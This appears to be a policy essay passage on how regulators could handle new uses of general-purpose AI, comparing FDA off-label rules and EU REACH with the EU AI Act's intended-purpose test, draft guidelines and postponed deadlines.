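The best-known proposals to borrow from these systems draw on drug approval. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) argues for a federal agency that could keep unacceptably dangerous algorithms off the market. *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models, under which developers would have to show that their models are safe.

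Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval, if applied in a simple way, fits the most advanced AI models poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and many different parties develop and adapt it. Unplanned uses make this problem worse. Clinical-style trials for all 630 of Anthropic's categories of use would cost about $12 billion at $19 million each, and some uses, such as advice on household plumbing, don't need a trial.

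An agency could instead approve a model for general release and review only its most dangerous uses separately. Similarly, the FDA might not review a medical software function that the maker has built in but locked, but the maker must get any required clearance before unlocking it. This approach would suit a distinct feature, such as the ability to operate laboratory equipment. Restricting a subject would be harder, because people can disguise what they are asking about.

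### Anonymous users and missing professionals

The chemical laws place duties on businesses, not on the person who sprays the carpet. An AI version would have the same limit, because nobody could expect Teresa to notify a regulator before asking a coding assistant about her brother, and most developers could not identify her if she did not.

A rule like REACH's fits institutions much better. It would have required Wisconsin's corrections department to tell Northpointe that judges were seeing COMPAS scores. Northpointe would then have had to assess the scores for use in sentencing or explain in writing why it would not support that use. Such notices would reveal many of the institutional uses that don't appear in developers' own records.

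However, REACH depends on the buyer having a supplier to write to. OpenAI gave Whisper away, so it had no customer list and no further deliveries it could withhold. A rule could still have required Nabla to do its own assessment of medical transcription, much as the EU AI Act moves some duties to a company that changes a system's purpose.

Off-label prescribing depends on a doctor's judgment, and most chatbot users don't have a doctor involved. A doctor can examine the patient and follow up later, and risks losing their licence if they are reckless. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has to judge the answer alone. The model can do part of the doctor's job by asking about other symptoms or suggesting that the user see someone, but the company that sells the product also trains the model that gives this advice.

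The record of off-label prescribing complicates this comparison. Despite doctors' training, nearly three-quarters of off-label use in 2001 lacked good evidence. Having a professional between the drug and the patient evidently does not ensure that anyone tests a new use, although the professional may catch a bad result in a particular case.

*Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* argues that doctors should have to tell patients when a prescription is off-label, because the public commonly assumes that the FDA has approved every use. A chatbot could similarly tell people when its developer has not tested it on the kind of question they are asking, without involving a professional or needing a regulator's permission. People would soon ignore the notice if it appeared on routine answers such as recipes, so it would have to be limited to subjects where a mistake could be serious, such as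 medicine for infants.

### Uses that appear in days

New uses of drugs also appear quickly. One study that Kadiyala and colleagues cite found that off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of its approval. But each of those prescriptions needed a doctor's decision, whereas AI users can copy a prompt from one another within hours. If a regulator took six months to write a rule, as the EPA did in 2025, an AI use that spread this way would no longer count as new under the EPA's test.

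A notice period could work better if it applied to a company's decisions instead of its users' ideas. For example, a developer might have to notify a regulator before launching a product for a new group of people. Even this could do harm, since a 90-day wait for Cowork would have left non-programmers using Claude Code in a terminal, without Cowork's extra protection for their files. A wait is easier to justify for a product that might help someone make a weapon, because the damage could be enormous and the delay would hurt few people.

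Regulators could also adapt REACH's quantity thresholds and require an assessment once a certain number of people use a system for a given purpose. Developers that run their own models could often measure this. A threshold of a million users would have triggered an assessment of personal guidance long before most developers studied it, but the few people who want to poison a neighbour's bees would never reach it. Rare and severe uses would need something closer to REACH's authorisation list, with a ban that applies at any quantity.

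### What a developer should do with what it knows

The FDA's treatment of knowledge seems attractive for AI because it would give developers one less legal reason to avoid studying how people use their systems. A similar rule would let OpenAI investigate emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and warn people about it, without a regulator concluding that the company intended the dependence. The rule would not settle whether a court should hold the company liable.

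Copying the rule outright for AI would be a mistake, though. The FDA can be lenient because it has already approved the drug for at least one use and a doctor decides on each new use. A general-purpose chatbot usually has neither safeguard. If knowing about a use had no consequences for developers, they could watch a dangerous use grow and do nothing.

The EPA's rule for suppliers is a better guide than the drug rules when the developer still controls the system. A drug company can't stop a doctor from prescribing trazodone for insomnia, but a chemical supplier can stop the next delivery. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has even more control. A regulator could protect the developer's research while giving the developer a fixed time to test, restrict or warn about a dangerous use it has found. The developer of a downloaded model is in a weaker position than a drug company,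 which at least knows which doctors to write to.

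## How the EU AI Act assigns a purpose to general-purpose AI

When the FDA decides what a drug is for, it can look beyond the company's description to the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies much more on what the provider writes about its system. This works for software with a single purpose, but the maker of a chatbot can truthfully write that its product is for almost anything. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is still deciding how to treat such a broad description.

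### How a stated purpose leads to duties

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets demanding rules for high-risk systems. Some other systems, including chatbots, have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Most systems face few rules or none.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside inspection, or a safety component of one, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democracy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes an employment example, software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

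Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its documents and sales materials. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes, but not how customers use the system.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside a system's intended purpose, so it does not make the system high-risk. A provider has to assess such misuse only if its system is already high-risk. For example, the maker of an exam-marking system, which is high-risk, must consider that a teacher might accept every mark without reading the essays, but the maker of a holiday planner does not have to consider that a border guard might use it to check travellers' stories.

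Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules, including those that only prepare for an assessment or improve work a person has already finished. The exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, roughly meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as how well they would do a job. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but it has to document its reasoning and register the system.

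The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write technical documentation and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment tools can do this assessment themselves. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and having a competent person oversee the system.

### Customers who become providers

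Under Article 25(1)(c), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. Unlike ISO's similar rule for medical devices, this rule can also apply to a company that uses the system only in its own offices.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes amendments from July 2026, this help covers enough documentation to check compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An AI provider can therefore refuse in advance,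 whereas a chemical supplier under REACH must at least respond when a customer writes in about a new use.

It is unclear what counts as modifying a purpose. The intended purpose is whatever the provider's documents describe, and a customer who puts a chatbot to another use hasn't changed those documents. If this is misuse, the customer is still only a deployer, with light duties. But the customer may instead have given the system a new purpose within its own organisation, which would make the customer the provider and bring the full set of duties.

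Most people who repurpose chatbots don't face this uncertainty, because the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity. Teresa would not become a deployer by asking a coding assistant about her brother.

### Why general-purpose systems fit badly

The rules for high-risk systems follow the EU's product-safety laws, which cover goods such as toys and lifts. A lift manufacturer knows what its lift is for, tests it for that purpose and sells it as a finished product. Claire Boine and David Rolnick were early critics of applying this approach to general-purpose AI, in a 2023 paper whose title compares it to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

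The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Someone can measure this for a CV sorter, for example by checking how often it rejects qualified applicants. But if an assistant's purpose is to help with whatever people ask, its performance is its success at everything, which nobody can measure. The provider could state a narrower purpose, but many people would use the assistant for something else, which is the general problem with assessing risk by intended use.

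Legislators addressed part of this by adding rules that do not depend on purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links the addition to the rapid spread of generative AI.

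The chapter regulates the model rather than the product built on it. In ChatGPT, for example, the model is one of OpenAI's GPT models, and the general-purpose AI system is the chatbot. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale effects on public health or security. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

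Adding rules for systemic risk was sensible, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever its provider says it is for. But these rules don't help much with ordinary repurposing. Testing a chatbot for systemic risk won't show whether it ranks job applicants fairly, for example. That is still covered by the rules for high-risk systems, so somebody has to decide whether recruitment is one of the chatbot's purposes.

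### The draft guidelines of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published a draft on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its opening part, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), covers intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14.

Paragraph 10 repeats the two definitions and states that intended use and misuse must be kept separate. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe their system's functions and uses unambiguously. If they intend the system for several settings, they should describe those too.

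Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost everything, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will "be deemed to also encompass ...", and the system will be high-risk. The Commission says this applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

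A provider can't exclude a use through its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. A line such as "not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" may well fail this test, since a hotel manager could read it without realising that recruitment counts as high-risk.

Under paragraph 13, providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. Paragraph 14 is a reminder to customers that they may become providers under Article 25.

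Paragraph 12 is hard to reconcile with paragraph 10. A foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system would count as intended until the provider properly excludes it, and as misuse from then on, even though the use itself would be the same. Still, the Commission had few other options if it wanted to keep a law based on intended purpose. Without a rule like this, a provider could sell a product for every use without taking responsibility for any particular one.

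The Commission does not appear to have published the final text by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 may still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, after a one-month extension. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25. These should explain when a customer becomes a provider, but they do not seem to have appeared either. The Act requires the Commission to write them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the Commission had decided to separate them from the guidelines on classification. This is unfortunate for companies, which need both to work out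 who is responsible for a new use.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Regulators will probably follow the guidelines until the Court gives one.

### A hotel chain that screens CVs

Suppose a manager at a hotel chain pastes 600 job applicants' CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to pick the 50 best candidates. Filtering job applications is on the Annex III list, and ranking people by how well they would do a job is almost certainly profiling, so the exceptions would not apply. If she had asked the chatbot only to put the CVs into the same format, one of the exceptions might have applied.

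Who has the provider's duties depends on what the chatbot's maker has written. The table assumes that the Commission adopts paragraph 12 as drafted.

| The maker's terms and marketing | Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Who is the provider for CV screening? |
|---|---|---|
| "An assistant for any task", with no exclusions | Yes | The maker |
| The terms exclude recruitment, but an advert shows a manager ranking applicants | Yes | The maker |
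| The terms, adverts and instructions all exclude recruitment | No, if they exclude the other high-risk uses too | Probably the hotel chain |

If the maker excluded no uses, the hotel chain has used the chatbot for one of its intended purposes, so the chain is a deployer. The maker should have assessed the chatbot for recruitment before selling it. If the maker had classified the chatbot as not high-risk, it might argue that the hotel chain changed the purpose and became the provider. That argument was more likely to succeed before the draft, because the maker could say that a product for everything was not intended for recruitment in particular.

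In the second case, the maker can cite a clause, but its advert contradicts it. A court that applied the draft's reasoning would treat the advert as better evidence than the clause of what the product is for, much as the jury in Minnesota ignored the words "not for human consumption" on synthetic marijuana.

The third case is the worst for the hotel chain. If using the chatbot for recruitment counts as modifying its purpose, the chain has to document and assess a system it did not build. The maker doesn't have to help, provided it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The chain could test the chatbot from outside, for instance by changing the names on identical CVs and comparing the rankings. But it could not explain how the maker trained the model, and the maker might change the model the following month. In practice, the chain would have to stop using the chatbot for recruitment or buy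 a tool made for that purpose.

A company could get into this position by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* considers a hypothetical case in which Microsoft bans using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but a customer's employee does so anyway. The article quotes Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, who calls the provisions potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. If the manager at the hotel chain had acted without telling anyone, her employer might learn of its new duties only when a rejected applicant complained.

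The answer is simpler if a software company builds a recruitment tool on the same model and sells it to the hotel chain. The software company has stated a high-risk purpose and is the provider of its own product, while the hotel chain is a deployer. Under the separate rules for models, the model's developer has to give the software company the information it needs.

### Whether paragraph 12 closes a loophole or makes every chatbot high-risk

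In 2023, long before the draft, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, and a group of academics argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers with a standard legal disclaimer. They said customers often lack the resources and access to reduce the risks themselves, as the hotel chain would. Paragraph 12 addresses part of this objection, since a company cannot rely on a bare disclaimer that its marketing contradicts.

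Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, reads paragraph 12 as having a much wider effect, one that overturns some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. On this reading, the maker of an ordinary office assistant would have to meet the requirements for systems that grade exams, assess asylum seekers and decide who gets a loan, unless it excludes those uses.

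Lawyers who advise companies also worry about providers having to classify their own systems. Horion, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says this "significantly raises the stakes for providers" because a mistake can affect other companies along the chain. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions in Article 6 may be narrower than many providers expect.

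Paragraph 12 would not make every chatbot high-risk, because a maker can still exclude the uses it doesn't want to answer for. Most makers probably will, since assessing one chatbot for everything in Annex III would cost far more than rewriting the terms, the instructions and a few adverts. The draft would stop makers from advertising a use that they exclude, but it could lead to longer lists of exclusions and leave more customers in the position of the hotel chain.

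Some makers may choose to support a profitable use properly. A company that wants to sell to recruiters could test its chatbot on CVs, complete the assessment and exclude uses in policing and border control. This would be the rule's best outcome, because the company that knows the model would be testing it for a use that employers want.

The more serious weakness is that paragraph 12 concerns only how a provider presents its system. Suppose the chatbot's maker excludes recruitment everywhere it describes the product, then learns from its usage data that 20,000 companies rank applicants with it every week. Paragraph 12 would still not make recruitment an intended purpose. The maker could keep collecting their subscriptions, while each company may have to do its own assessment, which none of them can do well. The Commission could fix this in the final text by treating an exclusion as ineffective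 if the provider knows that many customers ignore it and does nothing. Like the EPA's rule for chemical suppliers, this would require the provider to act on what it knows. It would need a threshold so that a single customer ignoring the exclusion did not change the product's classification.

### How observed uses could enter the law

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a system works in use so that they can correct problems. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination against women by a recruitment tool could qualify.

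These duties apply only to systems that are already high-risk. If a chatbot's maker has excluded every high-risk use, it doesn't have to monitor the chatbot in this way, so the law requires makers to collect the least information about the systems that people repurpose most easily. Providers of models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents, which partly fills this gap.

The other procedure is an annual review of the Annex III list and the banned practices. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first such review. The Commission consulted the member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The incidents came from a database that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles mostly from news coverage.

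Nearly half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, and a third of those, roughly 380, seemed to belong to the Annex III areas. It found a considerable number that the listed uses did not clearly cover, many of them political disinformation campaigns, but it added nothing to the list. Many member states thought it was too early for changes because the rules for high-risk systems had not yet started to apply. About a fifth of those who answered the consultation wanted to extend the list or questioned whether it needed new areas.

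News reports are a poor source of evidence about how people repurpose AI systems. They cover dramatic failures, but an applicant whose CV a chatbot ranked 51st would not know it, so her case would never reach a newspaper. The Commission also acknowledges that the database is incomplete and often gives too little detail to classify an incident. Aggregated usage data from developers would be a better source, but the Commission's method did not include any.

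One member state and several other respondents raised concerns about chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. Their classification also often depends on how the company describes its product. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for a specific condition would probably count as a medical device, while a similar one sold for "wellbeing" might not. Annex III covers systems that recognise emotions, but only from biometric data, so a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice could be high-risk, while one that infers it from what the user types is not. The Commission decided to monitor these chatbots and collect more evidence.

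The Commission could not easily have done more by itself. It can add a use to Annex III without a new law only if the use belongs to one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Companionship does not obviously fit any of these areas. The Commission has until August 2028 to consider whether to extend the areas, but extending them would take new legislation.

Even if the review added companionship to Annex III because people were observed using chatbots for it, a general chatbot could still fall outside the list. Annex III covers systems that their providers *intend* for the listed uses, so a provider could exclude companionship in its materials and carry on as before.

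Banning an observed use has been a quicker response. In its incident analysis, the Commission found many sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and concluded that the existing bans did not cover the systems that make them. An amendment to the Act bans such systems from December 2026. These findings probably did not prompt the amendment, which was already under negotiation when the Commission published them. The case still shows that EU legislators can act within a year or two when a use is common, plainly harmful and rarely defended, though few people would support a ban on asking a chatbot for company.

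### The postponed dates

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It postponed the rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems follows the same timetable.

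The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so providers find it harder to know how much testing is enough when the standards are missing.

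Until December 2027, the hotel chain can therefore use a chatbot to rank applicants without any high-risk duties under the Act, although data protection and discrimination laws already apply. The delay gives the Commission time to say who counts as the provider. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but chatbot makers replace their models so often that few chatbots are likely to stay exempt for long.
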